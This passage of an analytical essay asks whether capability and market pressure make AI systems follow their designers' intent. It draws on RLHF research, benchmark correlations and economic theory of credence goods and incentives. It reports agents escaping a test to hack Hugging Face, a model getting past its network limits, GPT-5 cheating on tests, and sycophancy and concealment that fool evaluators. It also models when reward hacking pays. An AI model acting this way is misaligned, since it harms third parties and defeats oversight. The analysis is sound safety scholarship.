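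GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence against the development claim. If developers had to get better at conveying their intent before they could make a more useful system, a model that finished tasks better than its predecessor should have stayed within its limits at least as well. But Jain described a trade-off. The new model was less likely to stop before a task was complete, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". However, OpenAI finds it difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also keep it within its permitted scope.

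An assistant asked to book a meeting room may find that it can't get into the booking system. A lazy assistant would give up, and an over-persistent one would find a colleague's password in an old email and use it. The employer would want neither, and would probably rather the assistant came back and asked.

A defender of the development claim can fairly reply that laziness is also a failure to do what people want. On this view, GPT-6.1 Astra got better at following one part of its designers' intent and worse at another. Garfinkel's account of training would explain this if OpenAI's feedback rewarded finished tasks more reliably than it penalised forbidden steps. This is a guess, because OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause. If it is right, training teaches a system to pursue whatever the feedback covers, and a company can make the system much more useful without training it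 to do everything the company wants.

### Harm before anything is on sale

Customers can reject a system only after a company offers it to them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Digital Trends describes the agents as trying to complete their assignment. They were capable enough to break into another company's systems before any customer could have refused them.

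OpenAI had asked these agents to hack and should have built a more secure test, but it obviously didn't intend for them to break into Hugging Face. The agents pursued something close to the task it gave them and ignored a limit that any human tester would have taken for granted.

The incident also shows why the house-cleaning example is too reassuring. The dust robot tears cushions only in a simulation, so its developers can safely discover their mistake by watching it. An agent with internet access may do real damage while its developers are still finding out what goal it has learned.

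A smaller incident followed on 20 September. Mint reports that an internal research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra), which was supposed to work offline during training, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added more precautions.

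Garfinkel expected minor failures to appear before catastrophic ones, and the events of 2026 fit that expectation. OpenAI had known since July that its agents could get out of a test, and in September another one got past its network restrictions. OpenAI noticed within minutes and paused much of its own work. But early warnings help only if developers fix the cause before they continue, and by September OpenAI had not done so.

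OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers by shelving it, but continued refining the underlying model. At this stage, people's protection from a model depends on the developer's own precautions, such as isolating the computers used to train and test it. Buyers have no say in those precautions and may not hear about a failure until the company or its victim reports it.

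## What instruction-tuned assistants show

The assistants that people use every day are the strongest evidence that following intent is part of competence. OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluently about almost anything, but it was a program for continuing text, and it often continued a request instead of carrying it out. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. After OpenAI had trained it to do what people ask, it wrote about the frog. (The researchers chose this example to illustrate the difference.)

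### How OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the training, which began with instruction tuning and continued with RLHF:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings.
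3. OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the first model by reinforcement learning.

The reward model gives each response a number. If response A gets the number *a* and response B gets *b*, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *b*))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance and a lead of two points means 88%. In the third step, OpenAI also subtracted a penalty when the model moved too far from the responses it had learned to give in the first step. Without the penalty, the model might drift towards strange responses that the reward model overrated.

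OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest one to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and about 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples of good responses. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to the full GPT-3, with 175 billion. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

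This result supports the view that competence includes following intent, because the raters valued training a model to do as people asked more than a hundredfold increase in size. But it also shows that a model can be better at following intent and much worse at another task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene, the small InstructGPT model scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%, yet the raters preferred the small model because it was better at answering them.

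OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino, Bangladeshi and American. The raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

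Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the raters couldn't see what those customers wanted the responses for. The raters had to work out the intent from the prompt and follow OpenAI's instructions about what counted as a good response. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, and they don't claim that this group was the right one.

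### Alignment tax and alignment bonus

Training GPT-3 to follow intent also made it worse at some things, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on standard tests and tried to reduce it by mixing more of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest models, with no examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF mixed with text prediction |
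|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading that needs counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing what happens next (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in text prediction recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation, but little of it on DROP. Some of the remaining loss was in performance rather than underlying ability. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the mixed model scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 69.8 for GPT-3. The examples probably cued the kind of answer the test required, since a helpful full sentence can lose marks when answers are compared word by word.

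Even a small alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability caused by alignment training, could matter to the release claim. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid one because it would give people a reason to use models that are more capable but less aligned. If following intent were simply part of competence, training a model to do it would not create this tax.

Two studies by the AI company Anthropic found that the effect of alignment on a model's performance depends on the model's size. The earlier one, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), used a prompt instead of further training. The prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers placed it before unrelated programming problems and tested models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The smaller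 models wrote worse programs with the prompt than without it, presumably because it confused them. The two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, wrote noticeably better ones. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly reduced the accuracy of models of every size.

In the second study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues used RLHF to train models of similar sizes. The small models again got worse at standard tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters got better when the prompt contained no examples, and did about as well as before RLHF when it contained some. Bai and colleagues call such a gain an alignment bonus. The large models gained on nearly every test, but not on trivia questions.

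They found the same pattern in programming, although the raters' conversations contained very little code and most raters probably couldn't program. They suggest that the large models had become better at following instructions in general. They argue from this evidence that companies have little reason to release models without such training, which is a version of the release claim.

There are reasons not to overstate the bonus. The gains in programming were modest, and Bai and colleagues got slightly better results by prompting the original programming model with a couple of examples. Their raters talked mainly to 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better than small ones. Chen and colleagues had also found that Codex wrote worse code after reading buggy code. RLHF didn't fix this fault in Bai and colleagues' models, which did no better than the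 originals when the prompt contained buggy code.

### New ability or old

If a prompt can do as much as months of work with raters, perhaps the model already had the ability. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities when it learns to predict text, and later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The lower scores on standard tests after tuning fit this idea, because training that mostly adds ability shouldn't cause them. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) cites work in which some tuned models did much worse on factual and reasoning tests than the models they were made from, and reports similar forgetting in its own experiments.

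Other researchers have found that the later training changes more than style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that models kept improving at mathematics, programming and other tasks as they were trained on more examples. They call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separated the superficial part of what training had taught from the rest. The superficial part explained much of the improvement in safety, but left a clear part of the improvement in mathematics and knowledge-heavy tasks unexplained.

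*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague terms. It proposes asking how short a program can be and still get a given model to do a task well. If a very short program is enough, the model already had nearly everything it needed. Like Chen and colleagues' criteria for latent capability, this test does not set a cutoff.

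Researchers have had much the same argument about models that learn mathematics and programming from automatic scores. To test it, they often measure pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem once in fifty attempts before training and almost every time afterward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that this training has mainly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already find. If the trained model instead solves problems that the original never solved in the same large number of attempts, the training has extended what it can do.

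*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to a small model and 29 school mathematics problems that it got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts. It was right on about 24% of single attempts, so most of these problems weren't far beyond it. A model with 64 attempts at a short numerical answer may sometimes hit on it by luck, which is a weakness of the test. In the same study, another 2,000 steps of training raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, which suggests that longer training can add some real ability.

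In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a hard problem never earns a reward for it, so it has nothing to learn from. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can get past this by making the model more reliable at simple steps, which it can then combine into solutions it could not reach before. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), holds that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may add new ability just beyond that. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) still described the question of whether training adds new abilities as open.

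If tuning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, then GPT-3 fits the picture a commenter described to Garfinkel, in which developers first make a system capable and then point it at a goal. That counts against the development claim. The release claim holds up better, because the extra training cost so little and customers liked the result so much that companies had strong reasons to do it.

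If tuning adds a lot of new ability, that would fit Garfinkel's view that goals and abilities develop together. But the goal would still be whatever the score rewards, so a model could become more competent without becoming better at following its designers' intent.

### Whether more capable models follow intent better

Another way to test the objection is to compare many models and see whether the more capable ones also do better on tests of alignment and safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) did this with 26 chat models. It first gave each model a capability score, which is a weighted sum of the model's results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The weights were chosen by principal component analysis, a statistical method, so that the score captures as much of the variation between models as one number can, in this case about 71%.

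They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means they are exactly reversed. A higher score on any safety test means a safer or better-behaved model.

| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
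| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by a language model | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Users' preferences between two responses | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
| Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | Three sets of attacks | −28% to −43% |
| Avoiding unethical behaviour in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the answer a user prefers | Sycophancy | −67% |

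For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which people have used as tests of alignment, therefore correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests correlate with each other.

Supporters of the objection can cite this as evidence, since people also preferred the responses of the more capable models. Ren and colleagues think instead that such tests mostly measure capability under another name, and that a company could use them to present a stronger model as a safer one, which they call "safetywashing". The correlation alone doesn't show which reading is right, because a stronger model, like a stronger chess program, can get better results without trying any harder to do what people want.

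The 26 models were also all chat models, which developers had already tuned to respond to people. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about what would happen if developers made models more capable without tuning them. Ren and colleagues also looked at models without such tuning, and found that MT-Bench scores still had a 64% correlation with capability and that some of the best untuned models beat many chat models. This supports the objection, since it suggests that a good enough text predictor will often pick up what a conversation calls for. But raters preferred the small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size, so making a model larger doesn't replace tuning.

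The objection does not explain the results at the bottom of the table as easily. ETHICS measures whether a model can recognise what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do. The more capable models knew more about ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues offer this distinction between knowledge and tendencies only tentatively, and they warn against relying on it without measuring each new test. Still, we would expect it if understanding improves with general ability but the willingness to act on that understanding has to come from something else. The results are from 2024, and developers have since worked a lot on several of these tendencies, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

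### Reasoning and obedience to explicit instructions

Several studies in 2025 suggested that progress in reasoning might make models less obedient. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them with rewards for correct answers. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested 23 of them on MathIF, a benchmark that adds instructions to mathematics problems. It uses 15 kinds of instruction, such as a word limit, and a program can check whether the model followed each one. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored only 50.71% under strict scoring.

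The study also found that limiting the length of the reasoning made models follow instructions better but get more of the mathematics wrong. By Chen and colleagues' criteria, the models were therefore capable of following instructions more often than they did, because a simple change improved their behaviour. But a user who asks for a correct answer in under 400 words wants it to be both correct and within the limit, and the change made correct answers less common.

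*When Thinking Fails* (2025), which also warns that reasoning can harm instruction-following, compared models' responses with and without reasoning on two sets of prompts. It found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and the change in how well a model followed instructions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the correlation was −0.07 on one set and 0.02 on the other, where −1 or 1 would be a perfect relationship. This counts against the simple explanation that models forget their instructions because they have written so much since reading them. Reasoning could still harm instruction-following by the same amount whether it is brief or long. MathIF's result might be specific to mathematics, or to forcing a model to stop early.

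*ReasonIF* (2025) gave six reasoning models instructions about how to write their reasoning. On average, the models followed these instructions 15.6% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the same kinds of instruction about their main response. They followed the reasoning instructions even less often on harder problems. One possible reason for the gap is that developers had mostly rewarded what the models put in their answers and had paid much less attention to whether the reasoning followed instructions.

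Results from 2026 were more mixed. A January benchmark, *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), found that nearly all models followed instructions less well when a prompt contained more than 15 of them, and that the drop was worse for reasoning models such as Qwen3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In March, *FireBench* (2026) tested 11 leading models on the kinds of instructions businesses give. It included three pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model, and the reasoning versions generally did better.

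Three pairs aren't many, but they are enough to show that reasoning doesn't always make a model less obedient. Perhaps developers noticed the problem and began to reward instruction-following alongside correct answers. If so, the 2025 results came from a fault in the training of particular models, and the developers fixed it much as LeCun would expect, because anyone could see when a model had ignored an instruction about its answer.

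The newest models have improved on the simplest tests. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. According to *The Compliance Gap* (2026), leading models at first failed between 20% and 40% of its formatting instructions. *ComplexIF* (2026) describes leading models as now nearly perfect on it. When an instruction is clear and developers can easily check whether it was followed, models seem to get better at following it as they become more capable generally.

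Models still struggle with harder tests. No model in FireBench scored above 75% overall, and formatting was a persistent weakness. ComplexIF gave models several instructions over a conversation. With three instructions, most models kept only about a third of the pass rate they had with one, whether they started at 41% or 16%. A pass rate of 41% would therefore fall to about 14%, and one of 16% to about 5%. A strong model had solved every task while the benchmark was being made, so the tasks were possible.

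The strongest models did better in *LIFT* (2026), which used long documents whose sections each had their own instructions. GPT-5.5 and other leading models were only mildly affected by instructions that applied elsewhere in the document, while smaller models kept getting worse as these accumulated. But this strength didn't help the leading models when all the instructions applied to the whole text. Tool use seems even harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a tool-use test in which no model completed more than 20% of the tasks while strictly following several constraints.

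Most of these failures look more like forgetting one of many instructions than knowingly breaking one for gain. They fit the view that following instructions is a skill, which stronger models tend to have more of. They are weaker evidence about whether a model that can follow an instruction will do so when breaking it would earn a higher score. GPT-5 cheated in this way on Zhong and colleagues' programming tasks.

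### What raters and programs could see

All these studies depend on someone or something judging the model's work. A program can count words, but it can't always detect how a model produced them. *The Compliance Gap* illustrates this with an instruction to read each file individually. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to read forty contracts one by one and list any that allow a tenant to leave early. If the assistant searches for a few likely phrases instead, its list may look the same as one based on careful reading. A benchmark that examines only the list would give full marks either way, and the lawyer would discover the difference only if a tenant left under a clause that the search had missed because of its unusual wording.

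InstructGPT was successful partly because human raters can judge things that no simple program can. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, many of them easy to score automatically. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models nearly four times out of five. Customers mostly wanted help with open-ended writing and brainstorming, and the collections had too little of either.

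But raters also have limits. OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip requests that they lacked the expertise to judge. It also told them to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this led to hedging in InstructGPT's responses. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the response was that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. A rater comparing two responses might easily mistake such caution for good judgement, even though it doesn't answer the question.

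Askell and colleagues ran into a similar limit when they asked contractors to compare assistants of different sizes. The contractors' preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters, but they saw little difference between that model and the one with 52 billion. Askell and colleagues didn't believe the two were equally capable, and attributed the result to the contractors' limited instructions and incentive to finish quickly. If those judgements had been the reward in training, the larger model would have received very little reward for the improvements the contractors missed.

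## Why checking matters to the argument

People who expect ordinary development to produce AI systems that follow intent usually give one of three reasons: engineers correct faults, training rewards good work, or buyers reject bad products. Each reason depends on somebody noticing what the system did. Engineers can't correct a fault that nobody has found. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including shortcuts that evaluators mistake for honest work. Buyers will keep buying a product if they wrongly believe it works.

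How soon someone has to notice a failure depends on who is checking. Evaluators have to spot a shortcut before they give the reward, which may be within seconds. Engineers can learn from a failure decades later, although that doesn't help the people who relied on the earlier version. Buyers have to notice while they can still go elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied sellers who keep their promises only because they would otherwise lose repeat business. They thought this situation was most realistic for qualities that are hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. A restaurant's regulars couldn't prove in court that its hamburgers had got worse, but they could taste the difference and stop coming. So buyers need to be able to tell good from bad eventually, but they don't need to measure quality precisely.

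### How noticing fails

Sometimes checking takes too much work. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. An office that uses an AI assistant to answer 2,000 letters a week has the same problem. A manager could check any one letter, but checking all of them might take as long as writing them.

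Sometimes the evaluator lacks the expertise to check the work. Someone who can't read Hungarian can't find the mistakes in a Hungarian translation. In other cases the outcome comes too late, as when a firm paints a steel bridge with a coating that is supposed to last thirty years and wants to be paid this year.

A system can also behave in a way that hides what it did, even from expert evaluators who check, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests.

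Finally, the harm may fall on people who aren't asked to rate the assistant. An assistant asked to find a table for Saturday night might book four restaurants under different names and cancel three of the bookings an hour beforehand. Its user would be pleased and rate it highly. The score wouldn't reflect the harm to the three restaurants, even though they would notice it immediately.

Three imagined examples of AI work help test whether these distinctions are useful. One system condenses a 200-page hospital record into a single page for a doctor who has never met the patient. Another plans a new district, like Garfinkel's city planner. A third runs an experiment and writes a research paper about it.

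| Why a fault escapes notice | Medical summary | City plan | Research paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking costs too much | The doctor would have to read all 200 pages | The council would have to pay for a second traffic forecast | Reviewers would have to repeat the experiment |
| The evaluator lacks expertise | Seldom a problem for the doctor | Most councillors can't judge the drainage | Perhaps a dozen people know the method well |
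| The outcome comes too late | A missed allergy may not matter for years | Residents move in long after the vote | Other laboratories may take years to find the error |
| The system's conduct hides it | The summary doesn't mention that some pages were illegible | The forecast uses whichever assumptions make traffic look light | The paper reports one successful analysis out of twenty |
| The harm falls on people nobody asks | The patient | Future residents | Patients whose doctors rely on the result |

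Almost every kind of failure can affect each piece of work, but the remedies differ. With a free afternoon, the doctor could find the penicillin allergy on page 143 that the summary left out. The council might still not know whether people will like living in the district, even with unlimited time and the best advisers. Even a brilliant reviewer can't see nineteen analyses that the paper doesn't mention, but a complete log of what the system ran would show them.

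The categories overlap, because concealment works partly by making checks more expensive. With enough money, the reviewer could repeat the experiment and discover that the result was false. Concealment is still worth treating separately because it can get worse as systems become more capable. For example, a hospital record stays the same length whichever system summarises it, but a more capable system may be better at making a bad summary look good.

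Checkability also comes in degrees and can vary within one piece of work. If the summary links each statement to a page of the record, the doctor can quickly catch a false statement, but the links won't show her what is missing. The patient might spot the missing allergy at a glance, because she remembers the rash. So one evaluator may easily check a part of the designers' intent that another can't.

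### Buyers who can't judge what they bought

Economists classify goods partly by when buyers can judge their quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of goods buyers can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of goods they have to try. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after use. Repairs are a typical example. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* notes that if a garage replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Bad results can mislead buyers too. A wisdom tooth that was healthy at the last check-up may start to hurt later, so the pain doesn't prove that the dentist missed anything.

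Some evidence suggests that sellers take advantage of this. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study of seven major operations. The average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of these operations. We would expect this if surgeons recommend fewer unnecessary operations to patients who can judge the advice. But doctors might also be healthier than other people, or more reluctant to have surgery, so the comparison doesn't prove that surgeons cheat.

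Partial checks can change how a seller cheats without stopping the cheating. Suppose a customer pays a garage only if the car runs afterwards, and can't see what the mechanic does. A dishonest mechanic will do a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. If the customer then asks to keep the replaced parts, the mechanic can no longer charge for work he didn't do. But he may now replace parts that were fine, if that is more profitable and the customer can't tell a good part from a bad one. Something similar may happen when a developer adds a check to an AI system's training. Checking that a research paper's data exist would stop the system from inventing them, but not from choosing the one analysis that gives an exciting result.

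Dulleck and Kerschbamer also offer some support for people who trust the market. In their model, competing sellers have an incentive to choose prices that make honesty profitable if customers are alike, if it is costly to go elsewhere for treatment after a diagnosis, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. Buyers therefore don't have to judge everything. Other arrangements also remove the reason to cheat. For example, a doctor who doesn't own a pharmacy earns nothing from prescribing drugs the patient doesn't need.

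Such arrangements may be harder to reproduce for AI systems, because customers can't easily tell what a model is aiming for. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), on generative AI in these markets, predicts that customers will assume an expert is acting in its own financial interest unless they can observe that it has different preferences. Customers can read a company's description of how its model should behave, but this shows only what the designers intend.

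The kind of good an AI system provides matters a lot to the release claim. Someone who buys a program can run it and see whether it does the job, at least for ordinary uses, but someone who gets advice on reducing their tax bill may never learn that a better option existed. They might be satisfied and keep paying for the same assistant for years, so the company would have no complaint to act on.

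### Rewarding the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that an employer who can measure only some of what she wants may lose by rewarding only that part, because workers can shift effort to it from the unmeasured part. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills the tests covered and less on curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who gave her geography students answers to the state's basic skills tests in 1989 to improve her own rating.

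Their example of a builder shows how the argument works. A homeowner wants the builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to take care over details, which isn't. The contract pays

*β* + *αx*

where *β* is a fixed sum, *x* is measured punctuality and *α* is the size of the bonus for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual it is. They also assume that the builder is happy to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and doesn't mind how he divides it.

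With no bonus (*α* = 0), the builder is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks, so the job is worth having. With a positive bonus, he earns more for every hour he moves from care to punctuality, so he moves them all and the job is worthless. A negative bonus would make him neglect punctuality. The homeowner therefore does best to pay a fixed sum, even though she could measure punctuality well.

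The result is this extreme because the builder has no preferences about how he divides his time. A builder who took pride in his work wouldn't stop taking care altogether to earn a small bonus. The more general finding is that the harder some activities are to measure, the less attractive it is to reward others that compete with them for the worker's attention.

The finding can also support the view that good behaviour spreads. Some activities make each other easier, so if teaching children to read well also makes it easier to teach them to think, rewarding reading scores may improve both. Something similar may have happened with Bai and colleagues' large models, which wrote better programs after training on conversations that contained very little code. Training a model on work that evaluators can check will therefore not necessarily make it worse at work they can't check. That depends on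 whether the abilities and habits that earn the reward help with the unchecked work or replace it.

A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in reinforcement learning. A worker on a fixed wage may still do good work because he likes the job or wants to be helpful. But a model that gets the same reward for every output learns nothing from it, because training then doesn't favour one output over another. The closest equivalent is to stop training on a misleading score and rely on what the model has learned elsewhere, for instance by imitating good examples.

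Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest other remedies that are easier to apply to AI. An employer can forbid competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them, much as a developer can prevent an agent from editing the tests. She can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer only the first worker a bonus. Dividing the tasks doesn't help when they belong to one piece of work. For example, a medical summary has to be short and mention everything important, and one can't sensibly give those requirements to different writers.

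*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this result to the rewards that designers choose for AI systems. Designers may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone on the way. Even when they know a task has several parts, they may be able to reward only some of them. They can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward it for letting other drivers in to keep traffic moving.

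Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the argument into a general proof about AI. Their imaginary AI agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy and clarity. The designers give each quality a weight *w* according to how much it matters to them. The evaluation covers only some of the qualities, and rewards each of those with a weight *r*. The weight that the agent itself gives a quality is

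- *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − *λ*)*w* if it doesn't

where *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' real aims. If *λ* is 0.4 and the evaluation gives every quality it covers exactly the right weight, those qualities count in full but the others count for only 60% of what they should. The agent therefore puts less effort into the uncovered qualities than its designers would like.

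The proof is sound given its assumptions, but someone who thinks training makes systems pursue their designers' aims would dispute one of them. They would say *λ* is close to zero for a well-trained system, in which case the agent neglects the other qualities only slightly. Experiments are needed to measure how large *λ* is for real systems.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse without limit as agents use more tools. Ten tools can be combined in 45 pairs and twenty tools in 190, and each pair can introduce new ways for work to go wrong. If developers' spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers will fall towards zero. That follows from their assumptions, but it is doubtful that the problem therefore gets worse without limit, because in their formula an uncovered quality keeps the same reduced weight however many others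 there are. If nobody evaluated anything, every weight would shrink by the same proportion, so the agent would divide its effort exactly as the designers wanted. As with the fixed wage, this is reassuring only to the extent that we can assume the agent shares its designers' aims to begin with.

Part one of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes what could happen to a whole society. Christiano contrasts persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. A campaign can try many messages on Bob and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't show in the same way whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that achieve results that are easy to measure over a short time.

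One of Christiano's examples is a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints and make people report feeling safer. At first this could mean better policing. But eventually, he suggests, the system would do better on these measures by hiding failures, discouraging complaints and giving people a false sense of security. The figures would look excellent throughout. He doesn't expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

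*What failure looks like* is a forecast, and Christiano offers no measurements to support it. People have long lived with crude measures such as profits and exam results, and have often corrected the ones that caused the most trouble. He accepts that they will go on doing this for a while, but doubts that they can keep up as AI makes the world more complicated. They could use other AI systems to look for bad measures, but he expects that training those systems would also depend on something easy to measure. This is a reasonable worry, though the second set of measures wouldn't necessarily fail in the same places. For example, an auditor might be rewarded for finding complaints that a police force had hidden, which is often easier to verify than whether a city is safe.

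### When a shortcut pays

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much checking a task might need. In this example, a model can do a task honestly or take a shortcut. Honest work passes with probability *p*, and earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Evaluators notice the shortcut with probability *d*. It loses *k* if they notice it and earns 1 if they don't.

On average, honest work earns *p*. The shortcut earns (1 − *d*) − *kd*, which is the same as 1 − *d*(1 + *k*). Honest work therefore pays better only if

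*d* > (1 − *p*) / (1 + *k*)

| Task | Chance that honest work passes | Detection needed if a noticed shortcut earns nothing (*k* = 0) | Detection needed if it loses 1 (*k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | more than 0.05 | more than 0.025 |
| Hard | 0.3 | more than 0.7 | more than 0.35 |

On the easy task, honest work nearly always passes, so it earns more on average than the shortcut even if evaluators catch only one shortcut in ten. On the hard task, honest work usually earns nothing, so evaluators have to catch more than 70% of shortcuts for honest work to earn more. If the model tries both approaches many times in training, the one that earns more on average will tend to become more common, even if the model never calculates which is better.

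Evaluators often check hard tasks least well. These tasks tend to take longer and produce more work to read, fewer people understand them, and the results may not appear for months. In Zhong and colleagues' records, for example, language models looking for cheating caught 86–89% of it on short puzzles but only 42–65% on larger tasks. Suppose evaluators in training caught shortcuts at those rates and gave zero reward for the ones they caught. On the short puzzles, a model that could honestly solve about 14% or more would get more reward from honest work than from shortcuts. On the larger tasks, it would have to solve at least 35%, and possibly as many as 58%.

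Some hard tasks are easy to check. A difficult crossword takes much longer to solve than to check against the answers, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language line by line, however long it took to find. On such tasks, developers have a good chance of rewarding honest work more than any alternative, even when models usually fail.

A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but it also punishes honest work more severely when evaluators mistake it for a shortcut. With a penalty of 13, evaluators would need to catch only slightly more than 5% of shortcuts on the hard task. But if they also wrongly accused 5% of honest attempts, and each of those lost 13, honest work would earn 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 13, or about −0.37, on average. Doing nothing would earn 0, so training might teach a model to give up on hard tasks.

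Greater capability affects the comparison in both directions. A better model passes more often with honest work, so a task that once needed close checking may need very little. This supports the view that competence and following intent go together. But people tend to give better models harder tasks, and a better model may find shortcuts that are harder to notice.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter in practice. A model can't learn a shortcut it never tries, and many tasks may have no easy one. Evaluators can also give partial credit for a sensible attempt or for admitting failure, which raises the expected reward for honesty on hard tasks. The calculation also treats every task separately, but a model rewarded for honest work on thousands of well-checked tasks may stay honest on a badly checked one.

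## Evidence from work that evaluators check poorly

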